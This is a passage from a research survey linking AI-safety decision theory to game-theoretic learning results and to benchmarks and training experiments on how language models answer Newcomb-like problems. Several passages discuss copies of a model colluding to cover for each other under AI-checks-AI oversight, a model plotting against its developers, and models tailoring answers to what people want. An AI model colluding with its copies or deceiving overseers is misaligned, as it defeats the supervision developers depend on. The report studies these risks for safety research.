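Even a very powerful learner has this difficulty. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter (not the Hutter who trained transparent learners) proposed in 2000, considers every environment that a program could simulate and plans optimally. No program can compute what AIXI does, so AIXI's hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI.

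### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, describes an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. One can ask the oracle whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, even if that program consults the same oracle. For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

| True probability of outputting 1 | Oracle's answer |
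|---|---|
| Greater than *p* | Yes |
| Less than *p* | No |
| Exactly *p* | Either, possibly at random |

The last rule prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answered yes 70% of the time, the program would output 1 only 30% of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

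No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate one. It finds rough answers to the first *k* questions that are consistent when every program runs for only *k* steps. It then adds another question and refines the answers, going back whenever it gets stuck. The answers eventually converge, which makes the oracle "limit-computable", but nobody can tell how close they are at any given time.

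### How the oracle supplies a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues consider every strategy that a program can follow with the help of one shared oracle. They show that a Bayesian player who assigns a probability to each of these strategies also has a best response among them:

1. The player's overall prediction is an average over all the strategies, weighted by probability. A program with the oracle can produce this average.
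2. From the prediction, such a program can estimate the values *V*(*a*) and *V*(*b*) of two possible actions, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It can then define another program that outputs 1 with probability (*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*) + 1)/2, which is more than 1/2 exactly when *a* is better.
4. It asks the oracle whether that probability is more than 1/2, and takes action *a* if the answer is yes and *b* if it is no.

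The last two steps are needed because no finite estimate can establish that two values are exactly equal. Ties matter in matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both players choose at random, which is rational only if each is exactly indifferent between heads and tails. When there is a tie, the oracle can randomise for them.

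Players who also have to learn what game they are in may still fail. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. Both could do better, but each believes that after any change they would probably never earn anything again, so neither experiments. The paper avoids this with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Players then explore enough that the probability of each playing nearly a best response approaches 1. The full proofs are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

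### Completing the original proof

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's result for known games followed immediately. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, say that the 2016 paper did not fully prove this. The new paper extends reflective oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs and proves that ordinary Bayesian players of a known repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time, although a Bayesian never needs to randomise.

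Earlier theorems had seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar proved that no set of strategies can meet four natural conditions at once. The oracle-based strategies fail one of them, which requires every randomising strategy to have a deterministic counterpart that only makes moves the original is reasonably likely to make. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that learning fails if arbitrary small changes to the payoffs remove all exact ties, but the new theorem does not allow such changes.

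Wyeth and colleagues also use reflective oracles to repair Self-AIXI, a 2023 proposal for an agent that predicts its own future moves instead of planning them. Its designers assumed that the agent's real policy was among its hypotheses about itself. Reflective oracles make it possible to construct a set of policies for which this is true.

All the players must use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real agents. They speculate that this assumption might suit members of a common culture or parts of one mind. The theorem also gives an agent no new reason to cooperate with its copy. Players may cooperate in a repeated game because they fear retaliation, but each still treats its own choice as independent of the other's.

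### Agents that include themselves in their predictions

Meulemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, drop that assumption. They cite Demski and Garrabrant for the idea that an agent is part of its environment. Their agent assigns probabilities to whole "universes", each of which describes the agent's own behaviour as well as everything else. After it takes an action *a*, it updates its belief in each universe λ:

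new weight of λ = old weight of λ × λ(*a*) / ρ(*a*),

where λ(*a*) is the probability of *a* in that universe and ρ(*a*) is the average probability across universes. The agent's own action can therefore tell it something about other agents.

For example, suppose an agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, it and the other player each cooperate 90% of the time, and in the other, each cooperates 10% of the time. If the agent cooperates, the first universe becomes 90% likely, so the other player cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, that probability is 0.18. With the payoffs used throughout this report, cooperating is worth 0.64 and defecting 0.36. A CDT agent would still defect, because it would put the other player's chance of cooperating at 50% either way. One could defend this choice, as in the smoking lesion problem, by arguing that choosing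 to cooperate does not change which universe the agent is in.

Meulemans and colleagues choose EDT because it allows new ways to cooperate and because current AI models, like EDT, use conditional probabilities to make predictions. They leave out FDT because they find it hard to formalise in their setting and not closely related to current AI models.

They also argue that an agent should expect others to resemble it. Their ideal agent follows Occam's razor, giving more probability to universes that a shorter program can describe. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents of that size take about 2,000, but two copies of the same agent take only slightly more than 1,000. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

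If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents converge towards what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly the best response given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with others'. Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. However, agents could cooperate or fail to cooperate because they are wrong about how similar they are. They converge to an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under further conditions.

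Meulemans and colleagues obtain the grain of truth in two ways. They extend reflective oracles to programs that generate the agent's actions as well as its observations. They also develop an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, and prove that it exists. This inductor can predict universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor to make predictions.

### Betting on unproved mathematics

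Bayesian theories usually assume that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, but real agents are uncertain about some of these consequences. In *Logical Induction* (2016), MIRI researchers set out the method Clifton's agenda mentioned for handling this uncertainty. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents it more briefly.

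"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

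For example, suppose the market charges 60 cents for each share that pays $1 if a given distant binary digit of π is 1, although only half of these digits are 1. A trader could sell one share for each digit, making an average of 10 cents per share and an unlimited total profit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore move towards 50 cents, unless someone finds a quick way to predict the digits.

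Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors recognise patterns in mathematics before they can prove them, and come to trust their own reasoning. Löb's theorem makes such trust difficult for agents that rely on proof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that the method also gives sensible probabilities to statements that nobody can prove or disprove, whereas a simpler market would only estimate whether a proof exists. But Critch and Krueger noted in 2020 that the theory gave no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

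### From beliefs to choices

An agent could use a logical inductor's probabilities to pick the action with the highest expected utility. Garrabrant showed in 2017 that this approach runs into the difficulty with counterfactuals, as in the choice between $5 and $10. Roughly, the inductor gets no feedback about actions the agent never takes. Making the agent occasionally act at random would help, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer do not think rationality should require it.

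Their *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which logical induction partly inspired, applies a similar test to choices. The agent faces a series of decisions, and in each round it picks an option and estimates its reward. Each of its hypotheses also recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
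- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An agent might face a choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and an option that gives 1 if the agent's program takes the certain reward, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew which it was going to choose, it would want to choose the other, which is a contradiction. But a hypothesis that recommends the certain option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right, so an agent that meets the two conditions learns to take that option.

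Such an agent can choose by holding an auction in which its hypotheses bid money. The highest bidder picks the option, pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so the agent never stops testing it. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, so it can never be one of them. This is less harmful than in the grain of truth problem, because the agent needs only hypotheses that deliver the rewards they promise, not a true model of the world.

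### Playing against similar agents

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that if an option always gives an agent at least a certain reward when chosen, the agent learns to average at least that reward. In a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies that always make the same move, cooperating always gives a reward of 1, so each copy must average at least 1, which is possible only if they cooperate almost all the time. Bell and colleagues' twins, by contrast, randomised separately, so their moves could differ.

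Agents that are not copies can also learn to cooperate, although each tries to maximise only its current reward. The theorem allows cooperation but does not predict it, because it allows almost any outcome in which each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. Suppose both agents nearly always cooperate, and a hypothesis recommends defecting, with a promised reward of 1.1. Defecting yields 2 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. To keep rejecting the hypothesis, an agent must find that the other player defects in at least 45% of the rounds in which the agent tests it. The two agents' defections must therefore coincide much more often than they would by chance.

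### Limits of the theories

These theories rest on proofs and have had little or no experimental testing. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", though they think approximations might lead to practical methods. Meulemans and colleagues cite a limit on the total prediction error of an ideal Bayesian predictor. The limit is proportional to log(1/*w*), where *w* is the prior probability of the true environment. This limit suggests fast learning in simple environments, but does not show when the remaining errors will occur.

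The auction is computable, but it guarantees good behaviour only in the long run. In one suggested schedule, hypothesis number *i* receives an allowance of 1/(*ni*²) in round *n*. The tenth hypothesis would need about 10⁴³ rounds to collect a total of 1, the largest reward possible in a single round. A good hypothesis could build up wealth sooner by winning auctions at low prices, but the theory does not specify how soon.

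### MIRI's tools without its decision theory

The grain of truth problem comes from game theory and AIXI from learning theory, so neither is a product of AI-safety decision theory. But the solutions build directly on MIRI's work on agents that reason about themselves. Wyeth and colleagues' proofs require reflective oracles, and Meulemans and colleagues extend the same construction. Nobody found a large set of strategies that worked until 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper, so the solution would probably have come later without MIRI. The theory of bounded inductive rationality also builds on MIRI's work, since it adapts the idea behind logical induction and Demski worked at MIRI.

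Much of this continuity depends on a few people. Leike and Taylor worked on both the 2016 and 2025 papers about the grain of truth, and Marcus Hutter co-wrote both of the 2025 papers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI-safety research, gave Wyeth a grant. The Google team is better evidence that the ideas have spread, because most of its members had no part in the earlier work. None of these theories uses FDT or UDT. The players in Wyeth and colleagues' theory reach ordinary Nash equilibria, while agents in the other two theories choose much as EDT recommends.

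## What language models say and do in Newcomb-like problems

The agents in these theories are mostly hypothetical, but companies already run many copies of the same language model at once. Language models are also trained on much of what people have written about Newcomb's problem, so they can discuss decision theories as well as face the problems on which those theories disagree. Researchers have tested whether models can work out what each theory recommends and examined which theory the models' own answers fit. In one experiment, they also trained a model against copies of itself and found that the opinions it expressed changed.

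### From one-boxing tests to DTBench

In 2022, researchers had a language model write variations on Newcomb's problem, then tested whether models would one-box. The models tended to do so, and the researchers warned that this tendency might undermine some ways of supervising advanced AI. For example, if a developer uses one copy of a model to check another's work, copies that treat their choices as linked might cover for each other without communicating. These early tests recorded only which option a model picked, so they could not distinguish a preference for one-boxing from a failure to understand the problem.

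DTBench, the Decision Theory Benchmark, tests models' decision-theory capabilities separately from their attitudes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions from a team at Redwood Research, most of them written by Oesterheld. The 407 capability questions have agreed correct answers, while decision theorists disagree on the 130 attitude questions. Given the same predictor, a capability question might ask what an EDT agent would do, and an attitude question would ask what the model itself would do.

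Random guessing gets 40% of the capability questions right. A second expert checked every answer, and the team believes a perfect reasoner would score very close to 100%. Cooper and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 98% by August 2026, missing about eight questions. The capability questions are therefore no longer useful for comparing the best models.

Models do less well on the rest of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, so a model may know what each decision theory recommends and still be a poor judge of the arguments for it. Sixty percent of the score depends on how closely a model's ratings of arguments match those of experts, and another 20% on whether its opinions are consistent. A model fails a consistency check if, for instance, it considers "A and B" more probable than A alone. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index, 73.6, against an estimated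 ceiling of about 91.

### More capable models agree less with CDT

Oesterheld and his co-authors published the benchmark in December 2024. They found that models were more likely to one-box if they had higher capability scores or did better on general tests of knowledge and conversation.

Anthropic has since repeated the test on its own models. It reports its safety tests in a system card for each major release, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a section on decision theory, as did the card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. According to the benchmark team, both cards confirm the link between capability and answers that agree with EDT.

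A passage in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1* explains why a developer might care whether models lean towards EDT. Such models might cooperate better with each other, even without interacting directly. That could amplify some risks, but it could also make beneficial cooperation with other agents easier.

In August 2026, the benchmark team examined the correlation between models' capability scores and their disagreement with CDT, company by company. It was 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only 0.55 among OpenAI's. Across all companies it was 0.80, and leaving out Anthropic lowered it only to 0.78, so the pattern is not limited to Claude.

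These figures don't show that better reasoning makes models less likely to favor CDT. For Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts the answers just as well as capability score does, so anything else Anthropic has steadily changed between models could be responsible. If reasoning ability were the whole explanation, one might also expect OpenAI's models to follow the line more closely than they do.

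Perhaps all models lean slightly towards EDT, and the capable ones are simply better at working out which option EDT favours. The benchmark team tested this using groups of capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. If the explanation were right, a model's score on the capability questions about a scenario should predict its attitude to that scenario, and its overall capability score should not improve the prediction. The overall score did improve it, so a shared leaning is probably not the full explanation.

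Other suggestions are more speculative. Anthropic may train its models on more text from LessWrong or influenced by it, and other companies' models may pick up the same leaning from training on Claude's output. Training in which several models interact could also contribute, although much of it is cooperative.

Models may also be guessing which answer other people want. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when given the ordinary question, but one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. Two-boxing was the most popular answer in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, at about 39%, so the model may have been deferring to them. Its answer to a single version of the question is therefore weak evidence of a settled view.

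### EDT or FDT?

The benchmark labels each attitude answer as agreeing with EDT, CDT, both or neither. It has no label for FDT, which also recommends one-boxing. thezvi argues that the models are moving towards some other pattern of choice, which a scale designed to separate EDT from CDT measures poorly. Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. Claude Mythos had a nearly perfect capability score but was far from giving the EDT answer to every attitude question.

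Yudkowsky has pointed out that one could look for combinations of answers typical of FDT. On the standard account, only an FDT agent both takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

Parfit's hitchhiker is another test. A driver will take a hitchhiker stranded in the desert to town only if the driver can tell that the hitchhiker will pay on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker has nothing to gain by paying, so CDT and ordinary EDT agents would refuse, and a driver who foresees this leaves them in the desert. An FDT agent pays, because it gets the lift only if it is the kind of agent that pays.

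The benchmark team agrees that its results cannot show which theory the models are moving towards. EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all the attitude questions, and only a few involve cases such as Parfit's hitchhiker or counterfactual mugging.

The benchmark also has very few questions like the smoking lesion, because defenders of EDT deny that their theory forbids smoking in realistic versions of it. According to their "tickle defence", a person with the lesion can already feel the craving it causes. Once they know about the craving, they learn nothing more about the lesion from lighting a cigarette, so EDT permits smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that such versions of EDT also recommend two-boxing, but the benchmark team considers their recommendations closer to FDT's than to CDT's. If the team is right, an agent that smokes and takes one box could be following either FDT or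 one of these versions of EDT.

The team also looked at where Opus 4.7 did not consistently give the EDT answer. "Updateless EDT" in the table is a version of EDT that chooses whole policies in advance, as UDT does.

| Type of question | Answers that fell short of full agreement with EDT |
|---|---|
| EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all agree | 13 |
| Ordinary EDT differs from updateless EDT and FDT | 2 |
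| The question mentions EDT by name, which makes EDT and FDT differ | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |
| The answer also depends on something other than decision theory | 16 |

If Opus 4.7 consistently followed FDT, it would not have given the 13 answers in the first row, because FDT agrees with EDT on those questions. In one of them, which resembles the smoking lesion, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, though FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend smoking. A hidden preference for FDT could explain only a few answers.

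The 16 answers in the last row come from what the team calls confounded questions. In one of these, an AI assistant is helping Alice program an AI agent and notices that the agent will learn to behave more like a CDT agent than an EDT agent. The model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as a CDT answer. But a model might prefer EDT and still think that the assistant has no duty to warn her. Such questions make models look less favourable to EDT than they are, and probably account for part of the gap that thezvi noticed in Mythos's answers.

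In another question, the model is told that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing in a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, and has to say whether it agrees more with EDT or CDT in light of this. Its answer depends partly on how much weight it gives to LessWrong users' views. It's also unclear how a supporter of FDT should answer, because FDT's recommendations are mostly closer to EDT's, but it evaluates acts more like CDT does.

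The team tentatively plans to add questions that measure updatelessness separately. It doubts that it can also measure the difference between FDT and updateless EDT, because cases in which everyone agrees that the two differ are hard to find, and one member knows of no clear case.

When researchers ask models for their favourite decision theory, the models usually name FDT or UDT. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 out of 100 samples. FDT recommends taking only one box, but Fable took both in the informal test, so the theory a model names does not reliably predict its choices.

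### A prize of $1,001

In early 2026, an informal survey covered three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max) and four American ones (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4). All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem and gave the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty, the puzzle about identical awakenings.

The survey then lowered the amount in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001 to test whether the models were hedging. With the usual amounts, an agent unsure which decision theory is right has a strong reason to take one box, since mistakenly taking two could cost it about $999,000, while mistakenly taking one costs only $1,000. Lowering the prize to $1,001 removes that reason.

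DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing, and Gemini became much less confident. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok continued to one-box, while Qwen declined to give a personal answer this time. The author concluded that models that switched had not been reasoning from principle, but the arithmetic does not support this:

| Predictor's accuracy | Expected value of one-boxing | Expected value of two-boxing |
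|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990.99 | $1,010.01 |
| About 99.95% | $1,000.50 | $1,000.50 |
| 100% | $1,001.00 | $1,000.00 |

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, EDT and FDT both recommend taking two boxes. DeepSeek assumed this accuracy, did the calculation and switched to two boxes, as an EDT agent would. Grok calculated almost the same figures but still took one box, which none of the three theories recommends on those figures. Claude answered that its choice should not depend on the size of the prize, which is right only if the predictor is almost perfect. The prompt asked only for the model's "personal" answer to Newcomb's problem, and different models may have assumed different predictors.

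A prize of $3,000 would have made a better test. With 99% accuracy, one-boxing would be worth $2,970 and two-boxing $1,030, so EDT would still favour one box, but a mistake in either direction would cost a similar amount. A model that switched would then be harder to explain as following EDT or FDT.

The author also asked about the smoking lesion. Qwen again declined to give a personal answer, and the other six models chose to smoke, though Kimi had low confidence in its choice. Choosing to one-box and to smoke is consistent with FDT, but also with EDT if the tickle defence works. The survey was small, and the results varied with the wording. Two of the models ran on the author's own account, where saved preferences might have influenced them, although an anonymous check gave about the same results.

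### Rewarding a model for defecting against itself

All these tests concern what models say. In August 2026, an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tested whether training several agents together could push them towards CDT, which was the worry behind the Manifund appeal.

The researchers wrote 32 scenarios with the structure of a twin prisoner's dilemma. In one, two market stalls sell the same goods, and each must either hold its price or slash it. Many scenarios used the same payoffs as this report, while in others a player who defected against a cooperator got 10 instead of 2. Some hid the game in a trivial task, such as writing a haiku, where mentioning a river counted as cooperating. In each prompt, the researchers told Kimi that the other player was another instance of the same model. No prompt contained the words "prisoner", "cooperate" or "defect",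 but Kimi reliably identified the game.

At each step of training, Kimi answered every scenario 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose that 12 of the 16 answers cooperate and 4 defect:

| Answer | Cooperators it meets | Defectors it meets | Total payoff | Average payoff |
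|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 11 | 4 | 11 − 4 = 7 | 0.47 |
| Defect | 12 | 3 | 24 + 0 = 24 | 1.60 |

The group's average is 0.75, so training reinforces defection and discourages cooperation. With these payoffs, a defector scores about 1.13 more than a cooperator whatever the mix of the two, so training favours defection unless all 16 answers agree, which leaves nothing to reinforce. But as defection spreads, the group's average falls from 1 towards 0. The value learner in Newcomb's problem fails in the same way, because always defecting is the only ratifiable policy.

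The researchers scored every answer against all the others, which removes the element of chance in pairing answers off, though pairing is closer to how two agents would really play. In a group of two cooperators and two defectors, for example, pairing might match the cooperators with each other and the defectors with each other. The cooperators would then score higher, and that training step would reinforce cooperation. The researchers expected the choice of scoring method to affect how fast and how steadily Kimi learned, but not its final behavior.

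Training had converged after 70 steps, and Kimi's reasoning in the market-stall scenario had changed. At the first step, Kimi noted that slashing the price was better whatever the other stall did. After going back and forth, it concluded that an identical model would make the same choice, and held its price. It held its price again at step 35. By step 70, it mentioned that an identical model ran the other stall, but treated this as a reason to expect mutual defection and slashed its price.

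### When EDT also recommends defecting

Defecting in these scenarios does not show that a model follows CDT, since an EDT agent might also defect. Two instances of Kimi have the same probability of cooperating, but each samples its action independently, so they may act differently. Whether an EDT agent should cooperate depends on what it already believes about that probability.

| Belief about the shared chance of cooperating | Other cooperates, if the agent does | Other cooperates, if the agent defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
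|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | 67% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Either 0% or 100%, equally likely | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

Under EDT, an agent that knows its chance of cooperating is exactly 50% should defect, because it learns nothing from its own choice, but an agent that knows only that it always cooperates or always defects should cooperate. An agent that considers every chance of cooperating equally likely should defect, because its choice will be matched with a probability of only 67%, and cooperating requires 75% with these payoffs.

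One reader of the experiment, who generally prefers FDT, thought FDT should probably recommend defecting here too. The training may therefore have rewarded a choice that all three theories can support. Kimi could still have associated defecting with CDT, because CDT offers the simplest argument for it and people often connect CDT with defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

### From behaviour to opinion

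Training in these games also changed Kimi's answers to abstract questions. The researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. Most answers that favoured other theories had named FDT, UDT or a similar theory.

After training, 24 of Kimi's answers to the attitude questions in DTBench changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed in the opposite direction. A split this uneven would be extremely unlikely if training had no overall effect on these answers. The net change of 22 was about 32% of the questions on which Kimi originally agreed only with EDT.

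| Subject of the question | Answers that moved from EDT to CDT |
|---|---|
| Choices involving several parties | 8 |
| A predictor | 7 |
| A prisoner's dilemma against copies | 3 |
| A stag hunt, in which cooperating pays only if others do too | 3 |
| Abstract questions about decision theory | 3 |

Only three of these questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, so Kimi's training also affected its answers to problems it had not trained on. Kimi could still tell the theories apart, since it answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly.

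Kimi's new opinions depended on how the question was worded. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational. Afterwards, it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it answered "no" all 20 times, both before and after training. Mentioning the forum seems to have led Kimi to bring up the arguments for cooperating, and it then reasoned its way to accepting them.

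Kimi seems to have criticised LessWrong when defending CDT, rather than adopted CDT because it disliked the forum. The researchers first suspected that training had also made Kimi hostile to LessWrong, because in an early run it answered the question about the 2013 survey by dismissing the forum's users as amateurs and choosing CDT. With more samples, CDT answers to that question rose from about 12% before training to 25% afterwards, so most answers still favoured EDT. Kimi also became less likely to call LessWrong users systematically overconfident, with "yes" answers falling from 80% to 58%.

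### Would ordinary training have the same effect?

The researchers made the effect as easy as possible to produce. They think a company is very unlikely to train a model on games so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. More ordinary training with several agents might push models towards CDT much more weakly and less consistently, but companies might also do far more of it. The researchers have no good estimate of the overall effect, and they acknowledge that developers might easily reverse it by training models to reason in the way the developers want. The experiment also involved only one model, and its result runs against the general trend so far, in which newer and more capable models tend to agree less with CDT.

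It is unclear whether developers should always want to prevent the change. A model plotting against its developers might find some plans harder to carry out if it followed CDT, because it could not rely on its copies to act as it does. But CDT agents may be more likely to get into "turf wars" with each other, which could weaken a company's internal security, and they may miss opportunities for cooperation that would benefit everyone.

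One possible defence is to teach a model to pick the policy it would want all its instances to follow, and then follow it. In the games above, such a model would always cooperate, leaving no defections for training to reinforce. But suppose that defecting against a cooperator paid 4 instead of 2. If every instance cooperated with probability *q*, each would expect

*q*² − *q*(1 − *q*) + 4*q*(1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 2*q*²,

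which is highest when *q* is 75%. The best shared policy is then to defect a quarter of the time, and training would reinforce those defections. A model with no reliable way to randomise would gradually drift towards always defecting. Developers could give it an outside source of random numbers, which the researchers consider safer than teaching it to randomise internally.

Another approach is to instruct the model to use CDT during the games. It might then attribute its behaviour to the instruction and go back to its earlier views once the instruction is removed. This could backfire if the instruction produces the defections that training reinforces. The researchers suggest testing such defences by having one team try to push a model towards CDT through more realistic training while another team tries to stop it.

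### Forum theories in the models' answers

AI safety motivated the research on language models, but most of the test cases come from philosophy. DTBench scores answers by CDT and EDT, which are older than AI-safety decision theory, and only a few of its questions concern the updateless choices that Dai and others studied. Those questions, and the dispute over whether the benchmark can detect FDT, come directly from that tradition. The Kimi experiment follows up the theorem by Bell and colleagues, who developed their ideas independently of AI-safety decision theory but with AI-safety support. The experiment doesn't rely on FDT or UDT, although the people who worried about the problem came from the AI-safety community.

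The models' answers show influence that citations don't measure. AI-safety researchers coined the names FDT and UDT, so a model that calls FDT its favourite theory must have learned the name, directly or indirectly, from their writing. The models' choices are much weaker evidence of influence, because EDT would lead to nearly all the same ones, and nobody has yet shown that the models follow FDT or UDT.

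## Similar ideas reached independently, and borrowed vocabulary

Three ideas in machine learning and game theory resemble ideas from AI-safety decision theory but probably have other origins: a learner can consider how its behaviour will affect what its opponent learns, a prediction can change what it predicts, and a player can worry that others will notice a plan to defect. In contrast, some sentences in a 2016 paper on deep-sea robots closely match a LessWrong post, although the paper's experiment uses nothing from AI-safety decision theory.

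### Shaping what an opponent learns

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent accounts for how its own policy will change its opponent's next learning step. Hutter later used LOLA in his more sophisticated transparent learners.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' settings, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner treats its opponent as fixed and changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁. With one setting per agent, LOLA follows this direction instead:

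∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

Here η is the size of the step the agent expects its opponent to take. The first bracket measures how much the opponent's settings matter to the agent. The second measures how the agent's own settings change what the opponent learns.

For example, suppose agent 1 copies its opponent's last move with probability *a* and otherwise defects, while agent 2 cooperates with probability *q*. With the payoffs used throughout this report, agent 1 averages 2*q* − *aq* and agent 2 averages 2*aq* − *q*. An ordinary learner in agent 1's place lowers *a*, because raising *a* reduces its own payoff by *q* per unit. But copying also increases agent 2's payoff from cooperating, so LOLA adds η × (2 − *a*) × 2 to agent 1's gradient of −*q*. If *a* and *q* are both 0.5, the total is −0.5 + 3η, so a LOLA agent raises *a* if η is above 1/6.

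Foerster and colleagues tested agents that remember only the previous round. Their payoffs are 2 lower than this report's, so the averages below have 2 added for comparison. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged 0.02 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94, close to the 1 that full cooperation earns. The LOLA agents usually learned tit for tat. A separate comparison mixed the two types and added a learner that expects its opponent to use LOLA.

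| First learner | Second learner | First learner's average | Second learner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary | LOLA | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| LOLA | Expects LOLA | 0.86 | 0.83 |

An ordinary learner would gain by switching to LOLA, whether its opponent was an ordinary learner or a LOLA agent, but trying to outguess a LOLA agent did not help. LOLA agents also learned to cooperate in the Coin Game, where about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when they had to estimate their opponent's settings from its behaviour.

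LOLA works by causing changes in the opponent's later behaviour, which a CDT agent would also take into account. It does not rely on the opponent resembling the agent. In a prisoner's dilemma without memory, the opponent always gains by defecting more, whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot change what the opponent learns and LOLA's extra term is zero. Two LOLA agents would therefore learn to defect even if they were exact copies, whereas EDT and FDT agents would cooperate with a twin.

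LOLA agents also assume that their opponents are simpler than themselves, so when two of them play, each treats the other as an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the method inconsistent for this reason. An agent that knows it is facing a copy of itself would not make this mistake. Each LOLA agent expects to influence the other without having to adapt in return, which may be why LOLA agents sometimes move away from a stable outcome.

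*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) calls the general approach "opponent shaping". Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner reused the Coin Game in their 2025 experiments with language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation later funded Foerster's lab, but LOLA predates the foundation, which started in 2021, so its funding cannot explain LOLA's origin.

LOLA is best classed as parallel invention. The FairBot paper was three years old by 2017, so it could have influenced LOLA, but none of LOLA's 47 references is to AI-safety decision theory. Foerster and colleagues cite a 2010 method that predicts an opponent's next learning step without trying to influence it, and a 2016 method for training two competing neural networks in which one network's update accounts for several of the other's future updates. Someone else could well have combined these ideas.

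The reference list includes work by Conitzer and by Tennenholtz on learning in repeated games, but not on programs that read each other. The acknowledgements thank "Paul Cristiano", presumably Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the FairBot paper. He could have passed on an idea in conversation, but the method uses no part of that paper. A draft from before September 2017 that credited the update rule to MIRI or the forums would change this conclusion.

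### Predictions that change what they predict

If a bank expects a borrower to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that affect their own outcomes. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that results when someone puts model θ to use, and let ℓ(*Z*; θ) be the model's error on a data point *Z*. They define two kinds of model:

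- A model θ* is performatively stable if θ = θ* minimises the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) on data from D(θ*).
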